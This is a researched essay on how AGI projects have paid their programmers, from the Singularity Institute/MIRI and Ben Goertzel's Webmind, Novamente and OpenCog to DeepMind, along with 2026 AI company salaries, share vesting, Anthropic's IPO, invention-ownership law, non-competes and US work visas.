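Karnofsky interviewed members of the institute in February 2011 and published notes with rough figures. The institute's expenses were about $500,000 a year, and over the previous year it had brought in $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000; Michael Vassar, the president, $60,000; Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, $50,000; and Anna Salamon, who was promoting the group's ideas to academics, $36,000.

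The institute gave visiting fellows room and board while they worked on its projects, usually for a few months. Three people in the programme, including Jasen Murray, who ran it, also received $1,500 a month. The programme cost about $15,000 a month. Together with the four salaries, that came to about $406,000 a year, or four-fifths of the budget.

The institute was spending five times the amount Yudkowsky had hoped would get two full-time developers started, but it had no full-time programmer working on a seed AI. None of its four salaried employees had a job writing software. Yudkowsky was turning his essays into two books, and Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition. Two people on the fellows programme were preparing demonstrations for an AGI conference.

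People with jobs elsewhere could try the work for a few weeks. In the summer of 2009, a software developer from Sweden used five weeks of holiday from a day job to help the Institute with the Summit's website, a forecasting program and several papers. The developer wrote in a comment on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* that their biggest regret was not getting in touch sooner. Swedish law guarantees five weeks of paid holiday, so the developer probably lost no salary. The call offered room, board and airfare but no stipend, and another reader replied that a month off work without pay would be difficult. Some supporters thought that people who could earn high salaries should donate money instead.

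### Arguments about pay

Reinhart had expected Yudkowsky to earn about $70,000, and pointed out that he could earn a fair amount more as a software developer in industry. In an earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), Reinhart noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar both reported working 60 hours a week. At those hours, $80,000 for 50 weeks of work is less than $27 an hour.

One reader of *SIAI Fundraising* still thought the pay was too high, and argued that someone who asked others to give up income to save the world should accept less himself and move the institute out of one of the world's most expensive areas. Yudkowsky had told other readers that his salary roughly matched what he spent on living space and food for two people, and that he was not saving for retirement.

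A defender of the location replied that the donors were in the Bay Area. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had begun receiving multimillion-dollar gifts within a year or two of moving to San Francisco. The defender doubted that Thiel would have supported an institute in Atlanta. The critic answered that Thiel could afford to fly, and that few of the staff were computer scientists who needed to be near Silicon Valley. Thiel's offer came soon after the move, which fits the defender's account better.

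Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, earned $48,000 a year and worked 60 hours a week. He said that if he were paid less, he would have to take buses to the eye doctor, an hour and a half each way, instead of a taxi, and would get less done. A critic suggested that lower salaries would let the institute hire more people. Others thought the institute paid too little. When it advertised a job designing courses for $36,000, one reader said the salary should be three to four times as high.

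Lower salaries would have limited recruits to people with savings, few expenses or unusual dedication. An institute that relied on 60-hour weeks at below-market pay was already close to a shoestring operation by Yudkowsky's 1999 standard.

### Enough money for its plans

Karnofsky was more worried about what the institute produced. He saw few achievements in areas where many people try and few succeed. He argued that a team with rare insight into AGI should be able to sell something harmless along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff answered that they had often changed direction, and that publishing generally useful knowledge about AGI could be dangerous.

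Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the institute's donors, defended it in a conversation that May, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). He thought its greatest contribution was pointing out the problem of AI safety. He compared asking it for commercial products to demanding that the cure for a fatal disease have some other use. This argument is a good reason to support research without a product, but it is weak evidence that this team could build a safe AI. Tallinn's other evidence was his judgement, as a lifelong programmer, that the staff were very intelligent and understood the problem.

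When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more funding would lead to substantially more activity, the staff said they had no immediate plans for more funding, though they wanted a small surplus for conferences and for hiring good people they might meet. They were also considering better living and working quarters. A team to build a safe AGI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork for it. Tallinn also thought the institute had enough money for its current work, though he wanted it to work out how to expand its research if it received more.

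In 2011 more money would not by itself have produced a team of full-time programmers, because the staff had not yet worked out what such a team should write. But the institute was still short of money. Reinhart found that its reserves would not cover a year's spending, and losing Thiel would have forced cuts. Room and board was also not enough for a programmer with a family, and the institute might never have heard from such a person.

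### Engineers at MIRI

In May 2012, Karnofsky published his reasons for not recommending the institute. That December, according to Timelines, Singularity University announced that it had acquired the institute's conference. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, and in April it announced that it would do less public outreach and focus on mathematical research into safe AI.

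Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, then made much larger grants. It awarded MIRI about $14 million between 2016 and 2020, including $1.46 million from another donor. MIRI began new lines of research in 2017 and recruited engineers to work on them. In 2018 it held eight workshops for computer scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality, a related charity. Edward Kmett, a prolific programmer in the language Haskell, joined MIRI that August. MIRI could now pay programmers to work full time, as Yudkowsky had wanted in 1999.

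MIRI kept most of its new research secret, so outsiders have little basis for judging what its engineers achieved, apart from Kmett, who continued to publish openly. The secrecy may also have reduced donations. MIRI's year-end fundraiser brought in $2.5 million in 2017 and about $600,000 in 2019. MIRI listed the difficulty of evaluating secret research among the possible reasons for the decline, along with lower cryptocurrency prices and changes in tax law.

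In December 2020 MIRI reported slow progress on the research it had begun in 2017 and said it needed to change course. Five months later, according to Timelines, it announced a gift of cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million from an anonymous donor, about twice its largest grant, and another worth $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network.

MIRI also tried paying people outside its staff. In late 2021 it offered $200,000 for a collection of interactive stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, to help train more understandable language models. It offered a further $1 million for a collection ten times as large. The offer attracted few people, and MIRI closed the project in May 2024. By then it was trying to persuade governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In June 2024 its researchers on the mathematical foundations of AI left to work independently.

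## How early AGI projects paid their programmers

Before teaching at Temple University, Pei Wang worked for Webmind, a New York company that tried to build AGI with investors' money. Since 1997, its founder, the mathematician Ben Goertzel, has sought money to pay AGI programmers from investors, contract work, government grants, private donors and a sale of digital tokens. A few other founders funded AGI projects with their own money. Much of what the programmers wrote depended on what the funders wanted in return.

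### Webmind

Goertzel and Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street strategist, started the company in 1997 under the name Intelligenesis. Pazer's family provided the first money in early 1998, enough for about three months. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), written a week after the company closed, Goertzel recalled that to survive until the thinking machine was ready, the founders had planned to use parts of the unfinished program to read the news and predict financial markets, which seemed easy compared with building a mind.

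By his account the predictions were good, but almost nobody would buy them, because so many people claim to have beaten the market. The company depended on new investment. A column in the *Wall Street Journal* brought in money from wealthy readers, a friend made a large loan, and a small venture capital firm in Chicago invested. More than once the money reached the bank a couple of hours before payday. Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the Swiss bank UBS, then became chief executive and invested too. Goertzel (2021), in *Goertzel CV May 2021*, puts the total raised at $21 million.

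Few of these investors had evaluated the design. Goertzel thought most of them were backing clever people during an internet boom. One partner in the Chicago firm pitched the company as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", since investors would end up with either a fortune or a good story.

They still expected the company to sell something. In an Intelligenesis press release, Goertzel said the company would build applications for finance while continuing the core AI work. The products soon needed different code from the main program, the AI Engine, because customers wanted small, fast programs and the AI Engine was large and slow. The engineers wrote the market predictor as a separate, simpler system, and later did the same with a program that sorted documents by subject. Both reused parts of the AI Engine, but work on them did little to finish it.

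Webmind grew to 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil, and about 45 worked on the AI itself. They rewrote its core in 1999 and 2000. By early 2001 they had more than 750,000 lines of code and all the parts were running together for the first time, but the program was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it. That March, *History and Current Status of the Webmind AI Engine Project* (Goertzel, 2001) predicted that the program would hold highly intelligent conversations in English within one to three years, but the company closed on 2 April.

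The internet crash had ruined many of its customers and frightened off its investors. An overseas media company withdrew after eight months of negotiation, and part of a replacement deal collapsed when one of the investors became involved in a minor scandal. Goertzel also blamed himself. He thought the biggest lesson was the importance of marketing and wished he had hired better marketers, even if he had to give up a few engineers. He also regretted being slow to charge customers for the weeks his scientists spent helping them. He added that it would have been good to raise five years' money at the start, as companies designing new chips sometimes can.

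A handful of the Americans and a few dozen Brazilians carried on without pay. Some lived on savings or a spouse's income, some took half-time jobs, and others kept full-time jobs and worked on the AI in the evenings.

### Novamente's clients

Later in 2001 Goertzel founded Novamente, which made its money from contracts. By 2008 it had more than 20 people, according to Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008), and its clients had included the defence company Northrop Grumman and the US Centers for Disease Control. Its programmers built search tools for US Army intelligence, analysed financial news and created virtual dogs for an online world.

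This kind of cross-subsidy needs many people on contracts for each person doing research. Suppose a programmer costs the firm $100,000 a year and clients pay $125,000 for the same year's work. Four programmers on contracts produce enough surplus to pay a fifth programmer to write AGI code, so a firm of 15 would have 12 people serving clients and three doing research. The firm can do better by looking for clients who need software that is also part of the AGI design, such as a program that extracts meaning from English sentences. The fee then pays for AGI work directly, but the client decides which part comes first.

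Novamente took the second approach. In 2010 Goertzel estimated that he and his colleagues had built about 40% of their design. He said that, beyond the basic infrastructure, they had chosen which parts to build largely according to the needs of application projects.

That was a serious problem for this design, which combined several methods, including logical reasoning, a program that evolved other programs, and a system for directing attention. Goertzel and Yu explained in *OpenCog AGI Toddler Project*, a draft funding proposal from 2011, that any one method would get stuck on large problems because it had too many possibilities to search. The other methods were supposed to help by narrowing the search, which Goertzel called "cognitive synergy". A half-built version would therefore have much less than half the ability of the whole, and clients had no reason to pay for the missing half.

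Government agencies would not fund it either. In August 2005 Goertzel told a mailing list that the Pentagon's research agency had rejected Novamente's application to a programme on models of human thought, without giving a reason. The US standards agency, NIST, had also turned him down, despite near-perfect reviews. He put the rejections down partly to politics. But he also admitted that there was very little money for AGI, that it attracted many applicants, many of them weak, and that reviewers could hardly assess a design like his from a short application. The US government had often paid him for narrower work, such as analysing genetic data.

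### Thirty-three people for $25 million

In 2010 Goertzel worked out the cost of building the whole design at a reasonable speed. The goal was a program that would have roughly the general intelligence of a toddler and would control a robot or a character in a virtual world.

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| AI programming | 10 |
| Making the system run efficiently on many computers | 5 |
| Robotics | 5 |
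| The virtual world | 5 |
| Testing, system administration, project management and documentation | 5 |
| Goertzel, his colleague Cassio Pennachin and a business manager | 3 |
| **Total** | **33** |

He budgeted an average of $130,000 a year per person, including overheads, in an American city cheaper than Silicon Valley. That comes to $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover computers and an office. Five years would cost $25 million, or about $35 million in Silicon Valley. Moving the team to Brazil or China would cut the total to about $13 million, or $10 million if he also replaced some of the Americans with local staff. Americans abroad would still have expenses at home, which limited the saving.

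He wanted to pay close to market salaries because the work needed experienced people, many of whom had families and mortgages. He did not think a team of new graduates could do it.

The sum was uncertain. Goertzel thought the project might take three to eight years, and eight years at $5 million a year would cost $40 million. A year or two earlier, he had said that $10 million a year would be ample and that $1.5 million might be enough if everything went well.

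A year later, Goertzel and Yu made a far cheaper proposal, to build an AGI toddler by 2015 for $3 million with about 15 full-time staff at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The annual budget of $750,000 was about $50,000 per person, a third of the American figure, and it also had to cover computers, robots and rent. New developers would earn $25,000 and a software tester $15,000. Subtracting the posts with stated salaries leaves $330,000 for the eight people already chosen, including Goertzel, or about $41,000 each. An experienced American programmer with a family could hardly have accepted that salary.

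Goertzel had talked to a number of people rich enough to pay for the larger plan. Many were interested, and he believed they would have paid if they had been confident it would succeed. But any AI professor they consulted would probably say that human-level AI was centuries away. Goertzel's 900-page account of the design was too long for a donor to read, and his conference papers were too short to resolve the donor's doubts.

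He concluded that he needed a demonstration striking enough to do for AGI what Sputnik had done for space flight. But he could not build one quickly without the money it was supposed to attract. A project that improves visibly with each added part can raise a small sum, show the result and ask for more. His design made this harder, because he expected little from it until most of the parts were working together.

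### What paid for OpenCog

In 2008 Novamente released much of its code as an open-source project called OpenCog, and both it and the Singularity Institute gave the project money to get started. Later funders each paid for a few people at a time.

| Source | People supported | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute and Novamente, from 2008 | some of the first developers | the common code base |
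| Google Summer of Code, 2008 | 11 students for one summer | separate small projects |
| Hong Kong government, 2010–12 | 7 programmers | video game characters |
| Hong Kong government, 2013–14 | 6 programmers | toy robots |
| Hong Kong government, 2014–16 | 7 programmers | characters that talk about films and other media |
| Jeffrey Epstein, at intervals from 2001 | Goertzel for a year, then shares of other people's pay | AGI research, conferences and the Hong Kong projects |
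| Addis Ababa laboratory, 2015 | 10 developers | OpenCog development at Ethiopian wages |
| SingularityNET, from 2017 | its own AI developers | a marketplace for AI programs, then a new version of OpenCog |

The Singularity Institute's support did not last. In 2007 the institute had planned to hire two researchers, one of whom would apply OpenCog's program-evolving software to its own code. Goertzel became the institute's director of research but never drew a salary from it. In a 2010 essay for the think tank IEET, he wrote that the relationship had shrunk a great deal when the institute changed leaders. In the comments on *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, a former visiting fellow reported hearing that the new leaders considered this kind of experiment too unsafe. Yudkowsky later recalled that some potential donors had refused to support an institute that wrote no code, and that backing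 OpenCog had not changed anything.

Google's programme paid students to spend a summer on open-source software. According to Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), the best projects were "summer sized chunks" that were useful on their own. One student replaced the core of an English parser with a faster method, but needed a couple more months to finish and was still working on it in November. Eleven students working about three months each add up to less than three years of full-time work. The programme returned in later years, with eight projects in 2009 and 14 in 2015. It suited a project with many separable parts, but in three months a student could do little about how those parts worked together.

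The Hong Kong grants paid for the longest continuous work. The government supplied 90% of the money, and a company had to contribute the other 10%. For the toy robot project, the government gave $342,000 and Novamente $38,000, according to *Creating Intelligent Humanoid Robots Using the OpenCog AGI Architecture* (Goertzel, 2013). The project also had to promise something that Hong Kong businesses might sell. OpenCog's programmers moved from game characters to robots to conversation as one grant followed another.

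The $380,000 paid for six doctoral students and junior programmers. Goertzel wrote the 2013 document to ask Epstein's foundation to fund an experienced AI researcher and a senior developer as well. He called the existing project an "underfunded university-research-lab type initiative" and expected the two hires to at least double its productivity. He also asked for help paying Novamente's share, because the company was short of money.

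Epstein, a financier, was convicted in 2008 of offences that included soliciting prostitution from a minor. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel puts Epstein's total support at about $360,000 over some 17 years. The largest payment was $100,000 in 2001 for a one-year fellowship at the University of New Mexico. According to The Beachcomber's *After Epstein* (2026), the fellowship paid his rent after Webmind closed. Goertzel told the newspaper that Epstein gave money without much paperwork or many conditions. Such funding is very attractive to a researcher whose formal applications keep failing, which partly explains the dependence on a single donor. According to Epstein Wiki's *Ben Goertzel*, Goertzel says he did not know about Epstein's abuse and regrets accepting the money.

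Because of the matching rule, fairly small gifts could help secure much larger grants. The *South China Morning Post* found that Epstein's backing helped Goertzel secure at least HK$8.9 million ($1.14 million) in Hong Kong grants, according to Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026). If all of those grants required a 10% contribution, the private share would have been about $127,000. Epstein Wiki, citing the same newspaper, puts Epstein's commitment at $113,000 or more, which would have covered most of that share.

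### The SingularityNET token sale

In 2017 Goertzel founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace where people could offer AI programs and charge for their use in a digital token. That December it raised about $36 million by selling the tokens to the public, reportedly in about a minute. Buyers received no shares in a company. Most presumably hoped the tokens would rise in price, which would happen only if other people wanted them.

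The project's programmers therefore had to build the marketplace, including software to list the programs and collect payments through a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. This work did not make an AI more intelligent, but the sale also gave Goertzel an organisation that could pay for AGI research without a new grant every two years. The organisation later began Hyperon, a thorough redesign of OpenCog.

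The older version of OpenCog has no steady income. On the project's GitHub page in 2026, its maintainers say that the commercial projects built on OpenCog "don't pay the bills". They offer paid support to businesses and invite bored software developers to help. They describe the core, a database for storing and connecting knowledge, as active and stable, but list many other parts as "fossils" that turned out to be unworkable, including the original programs for reasoning and attention and the one that evolved other programs.

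### DeepMind's investors

Shane Legg, who had worked at Webmind, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis were researchers at University College London and could have tried to build a group there. They decided that becoming professors and winning enough grants would take too long, and that a company could raise money for a large team much sooner.

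DeepMind's founders approached Peter Thiel at the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference, and he became one of their first large investors. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk also invested. So two of the institute's donors put money into a different AGI project in the year Goertzel published his $25 million budget. DeepMind had no product to sell either, but its investors could hope to profit from selling the company.

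DeepMind also chose problems on which an outsider could see progress. Its researchers tested a learning program on old Atari video games, which give a score. In December 2013 they reported that a single method, working only from the screen image and the score, had beaten earlier programs on six of seven games and a skilled human on three. Google bought the company the next month for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. The founders no longer had to look for investors, and their programmers gained access to Google's computers.

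The Atari program was much less ambitious than an AGI toddler, but it worked on its own and anyone could compare the scores. DeepMind escaped Goertzel's circle by getting money before it had a demonstration. Investors paid its programmers for three years because of the founders' records. Hassabis had a doctorate in neuroscience and had already run a video game company, and Legg had written a thesis on machine intelligence.

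### Founders who paid for themselves

A founder with enough money can fund the work without investors or clients. Peter Voss built a business software company in South Africa, took it public, and spent several years studying intelligence before starting an AGI company in California in 2001. He paid for much of the early work himself, so his small team could follow his theory without first convincing anyone else. The company later turned to automating telephone calls for businesses, which brought in revenue but also meant it had to satisfy customers.

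John Carmack, the lead programmer of the video game *Doom*, gave up most of his duties at Facebook's virtual reality business in 2019 to study AGI, at first largely alone. He could afford to work without pay effectively indefinitely, but in 2022 he raised $20 million from investors for his company, Keen Technologies. He said that he could have put up the whole sum himself, but that he would be more focused with other people's money at stake.

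As Carmack's reason suggests, a wealthy founder who finances a project alone may continue with a mistaken design for years, whereas a client who dislikes the software stops paying and an investor can refuse the next round. Self-financing can also keep a sound but unfashionable idea going after others have lost interest. Few programmers can afford it, however. At the rate in Goertzel's budget, a founder would need $650,000 to employ one other person for five years.

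### Were the investors right to doubt?

Goertzel has always said that his forecasts assumed adequate funding, and no funder ever gave him a full team for five uninterrupted years. On that view, his design never had a fair test. A sceptic would answer that investors were right about the design and that it would have failed on a larger scale with more money.

The sceptic has a good deal of evidence. Webmind raised $21 million, nearly as much as the $25 million Goertzel wanted in 2010, and its AI team of 45 was larger than the 33 people in his plan. Much of the money went on products, but the AI team had nearly three years and finished with a program that ran too slowly to be taught. The Hong Kong grants then paid six or seven programmers for most of the time between 2010 and 2016. That was perhaps 35 years of work in total, about a fifth of the 165 in the 2010 plan. Even from junior staff working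 on games and toys, that much effort might have produced some sign that the parts helped one another as Goertzel expected. It did not produce the Sputnik he was looking for, and OpenCog's own maintainers later abandoned several of the parts.

The token sale raised more than the whole five-year budget, but no AGI toddler had appeared five years later. However, the money also had to pay for the marketplace. Buyers had paid in cryptocurrency, which lost most of its value in 2018, so the project may have had much less than $36 million to spend.

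After salaries, Goertzel's budget also left only $700,000 a year for both hardware and the office. The AI systems that later showed broad ability were large neural networks, and by 2020 training a single one cost millions of dollars in computer time. A team that spent the $25 million as he proposed would have had far too little computing power to discover this approach.

The investors were not necessarily good judges. Webmind's backers invested without understanding the design, and they left because the stock market crashed. Investors in 2010 had better reasons for caution, including a missed forecast and a design that could not show much until it was nearly complete. Because of their doubts, the programmers spent years on virtual dogs, genetic data and toy robots so that they could work on AGI at all. The shortage of money explains why Goertzel's programmers had so few hours for AGI, but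 it does much less to explain why they did not build one in those hours.

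## AI company pay, employment contracts and work visas

Goertzel's programmers worked on AGI only as far as clients and grant-makers allowed. By 2026, programmers could apply for salaried jobs building AI that improves AI. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* advertises jobs on a Recursive Self-Improvement team, which builds systems to speed up the company's research and eventually carry it out. Such systems are fairly close to the seed AI that Yudkowsky once hoped to start building with two salaries of $50,000.

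A job at an AI company pays programmers enough to live on while they work on advanced AI software. It also makes it harder for them to do such work anywhere else, because the company usually owns what its engineers write and they receive part of their pay only if they stay. Foreign engineers may also need the job to remain in the country.

### Salaries and shares

The salaries below come mostly from job postings. OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026) was for people early in their careers, and *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* (2026) was for an Anthropic team that works against misuse of the company's models. The nonprofit figure comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds AI safety work.

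| Employer | Post | Salary | Shares as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | early-career researcher or engineer | $295,000 | yes |
| OpenAI | research engineer, reasoning | $295,000–$445,000 | yes |
| OpenAI | research engineer, "personal AGI" | $380,000–$500,000 | yes |
| Anthropic | research engineer, January 2026 | $315,000–$340,000 | yes |
| Anthropic | research engineer, Safeguards Labs | $350,000–$850,000 | yes |
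| Survival and Flourishing Corp | software engineer | $250,000–$350,000 | no |
| UK AI Security Institute | research engineer, 2025 postings | £65,000–£145,000 | no |
| US federal government | most civil servants | at most about $200,000 | no |
| All US employers | software developer, median for May 2024 | $133,080 | sometimes |

Survival and Flourishing Corp, which organises grants for Jaan Tallinn and other donors, offers engineers about the same salary as OpenAI offers beginners. The jobs are remote, so an engineer could live somewhere cheaper than San Francisco, but the work is building grant-making software rather than AI systems. Many safety charities pay less. The British institute hires people to test advanced models, but its top advertised salary is £145,000, or roughly $190,000 at about $1.30 to the pound. That is nearly two-thirds of OpenAI's starting salary, excluding shares.

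Shares make a much larger difference than salary. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated from the company's filing that it spent an average of $106,920 a month per employee in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year. A salary of $350,000 is about $29,000 a month, so most of the average is probably shares and bonuses. The average covers all staff, and a few very large packages could put it well above what a typical engineer receives.

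### Leaving halfway through a vesting schedule

Employees typically earn their shares over four years, a process called vesting. Suppose an engineer has a salary of $350,000 and a grant of shares worth $1.6 million, a quarter of which vests each year. After two years the engineer owns half the shares and can leave without losing them. The table shows what the engineer would give up over the next two years by leaving at that point.

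| | Share price unchanged | Share price tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | $800,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Salary, if the next job is at a nonprofit paying $300,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total for the nonprofit job** | **$900,000** | **$2,500,000** |
| Salary, if the engineer lives on a $96,000 grant instead | $508,000 | $508,000 |
| **Total for the grant** | **$1,308,000** | **$2,908,000** |

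A nonprofit that nearly matches the salary therefore replaces only a small part of the pay an engineer would give up. Waiting two more years may not help either, because companies often add new grants. An engineer who receives another $400,000 of shares every year, with each grant vesting over four years, will always have between $600,000 and $1 million in unvested shares.

Leaving a private company can also require cash. Many employees hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and often have to use them within about 90 days of leaving. Buying 50,000 shares at $3 each costs $150,000. They may also owe tax on the difference between that price and the shares' current value, even though they can't yet sell the shares.

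Not everyone with a large pay package stays. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, a year after joining on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

### What Anthropic's flotation changed

Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI let current and former staff sell $6.6 billion of shares to investors. An initial public offering (IPO) opens a public market for a company's shares. Anthropic's IPO took place on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share.

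Anthropic staff held options with an average purchase price of $2.91, each worth about $80 at the offer price, according to Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counts 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, promises of shares that cost the employee nothing. After subtracting the purchase price of the options, the options and stock units together were worth about $227 billion, an average of $43 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees.

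That average is a poor guide to what most employees will receive. It includes unvested awards, ignores tax, and attributes former employees' awards to current ones. The founders and earliest hires also did far better than the rest. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each, which would put the typical employee near that figure. Someone who joins now receives shares at the market price rather than $2.91 options.

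Staff cannot sell all their shares immediately after an IPO because of a lock-up, an agreement that stops existing shareholders from selling for a period. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) adds that further blocks of shares can be sold through the following year. The price may change a lot in the meantime; the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30.

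An employee with $4 million of vested shares at the offer price could have sold $400,000 of them on the first day. If tax took half, the remaining $200,000 would support the programmer in the earlier examples for 40 months. Selling another 35% of the original shares at the same price would add 140 months, for a total of 15 years, or five years for someone who spends three times as much.

So the flotation lets thousands of people work independently who could not easily have afforded to before. It also means that anyone with unvested shares would lose more money by leaving early.

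### Who owns code written at home

An engineer who keeps the job and writes a separate program in the evenings may not own that program. Most technology companies require employees to assign their inventions to the company, and some contracts cover work done at home.

California Labor Code section 2870 prevents employers from using these clauses to claim an invention that an employee develops entirely in their own time and without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. The employer can still claim the invention if it relates to the employer's business or to its current or demonstrably expected research, or if it results from the employee's work for the employer. In a lawsuit, the employee has to prove that the protection applies.

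The first exception makes the law much less useful to people at AI companies. A programmer at a payroll company who uses a home computer to write a tool for training neural networks probably owns it, but OpenAI would have a strong claim to the same tool if one of its engineers wrote it the same way. Working in a different department may not help, because in *Cadence v. Bhandari* (2007) a federal court in California compared the invention with the employer's whole business, not just the employee's own job. An engineer who uses a coding agent on the company's account may also lose the protection, since the agent is arguably company equipment.

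In British law, who owns an employee's work depends first on the employee's duties. An employer owns the copyright in code that an employee writes in the course of employment, so it is more likely to own a research engineer's AI side project than a payroll programmer's. Contracts can extend the employer's claim to copyright, but the Patents Act 1977 prevents them from reducing an employee's rights in their own inventions.

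### Permission for outside projects

An employer that owns no part of a side project may still forbid it as a conflict of interest, and employees everywhere owe some duty not to compete with their employer while they work there. Many contracts therefore require approval for outside work.

Some companies have made it easier for employees to own their personal projects. Google employees can ask a committee to give up the company's claim to a project. In 2017 GitHub, which hosts open-source code, published a model contract under which the employer claims only work done for the company or as part of the job. An engineer in doubt is safer getting written permission before writing any code, since an open-source project with unclear ownership may lose its users.

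Employees must keep a company's secrets even after they leave. They can use their general skill elsewhere, but not trade secrets such as an unpublished training method. This can be awkward for someone who leaves to build a similar system independently, because they may struggle to prove that they worked out a method afresh. Companies have sued over trade secrets, as xAI did in August 2025 when it accused a former engineer of taking its secrets to OpenAI.

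### Non-competes and paid notice

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a rival, or starting one, for a set time. California has long refused to enforce these clauses against employees, and since 2024 its law has also covered contracts signed in other states. Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters there, so their engineers can usually join a competitor as soon as they resign.

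Rules on noncompete agreements differ between states. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a national ban in 2024, but a Texas court set it aside before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. Washington State, where Microsoft and Amazon are based, has so far protected only employees who earn less than a threshold that AI engineers easily exceed. Since July 2025, Florida has let employers hold some highly paid staff to noncompetes for up to four years.

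British courts enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. In November 2025, the government published options for restricting or banning these clauses. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of six months for some British staff and a year for some senior researchers, and paid them during that time.

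British employers also use garden leave, in which a departing employee stays at home on full pay during the notice period. Someone who spends six months of garden leave on independent research is still an employee, so the rules on outside work and inventions still apply. A non-compete that starts after the job ends gives them more freedom. It often allows unpaid research or a job at a safety charity, because neither competes with the company, but it can easily stop someone from founding an AI start-up.

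### OpenAI and its former employees' shares

Vested pay is normally safe, but Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI staff could lose theirs if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Their vested units gave them a share of future profits. OpenAI also controlled who could take part in its share sales, so employees might have been unable to sell even the units they kept.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He said that the units he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested units and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and carried Altman's signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units, and it released most of them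 from the promise.

For a safety researcher, the promise not to criticise the company could have been worse than a non-compete, because many independent safety jobs involve evaluating AI companies in public. Under current law, much still depends on the wording of each share plan. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it does not give all former employees a general right to criticise. A public market for the shares helps more directly, because a company can't use shares as leverage once a former employee has sold them.

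### Work visas in the United States

A foreign engineer with enough savings for 15 years may still be unable to live on them in the US without a job. The H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, lets its holder work only for an employer that has petitioned for them. Once the job ends, the holder generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change to a different immigration status or leave the country.

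The visa also restricts side projects. Writing a program as a hobby and publishing it free is generally safe, but taking sponsorship or a stipend for it is likely to count as unauthorised work. Unpaid work for a start-up is risky, because the authorities may treat it as employment if a company would normally pay someone to do it. Since January 2025 founders have been able to get an H-1B through a company they control, but the company must pay them a proper salary, and each of the first two approvals lasts at most 18 months.

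Most companies have to enter a lottery to hire new H-1B workers, but universities and some nonprofit research organisations do not. NTD's *Federal Judge Upholds Trump’s $100,000 Fee for H-1B Visas* reports that the lottery has favoured higher-paid applicants since 27 February 2026. This helps AI companies and hurts small organisations that pay modestly.

In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B visa petitions. Few charities could have paid it. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck the fee down on 8 June 2026, and according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *$100K H-1B Fee No Longer in Effect at This Time* (2026), an appeals court refused on 24 July to restore it while the government appealed. Visaserve's *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again* reports that the immigration agency then stopped collecting the fee but intended to resume if a court allowed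 it. Another federal court had found the fee lawful in December 2025, so it could still return.

The ordinary H-1B visa fees still apply. They include $215 to enter the lottery, according to Alma, a company that handles visa applications, and total about $3,600 for a large employer's first petition, before legal costs. Alma also says the $100,000 fee never applied to people already in the country who changed employers.

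Programmers who already have publications, prizes or well-known software have better options. The O-1A visa, for people of extraordinary ability, has no lottery but needs a US petitioner. An agent can file for someone with several clients, and a founder's own company may be able to file too. People can also apply without an employer for two kinds of green card, one for extraordinary ability and one for work in the national interest, though applicants born in India or China may wait years. Once they are permanent residents, they can live on savings or a grant.

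Companies often handle the visa process for their staff. Anthropic says in the Safeguards Labs posting that it retains an immigration lawyer and will make "every reasonable effort" to get a successful candidate a visa. A foundation that gives an individual a $96,000 grant does not become their employer, so the grant does not solve the recipient's visa problems.

### Work visas in Britain

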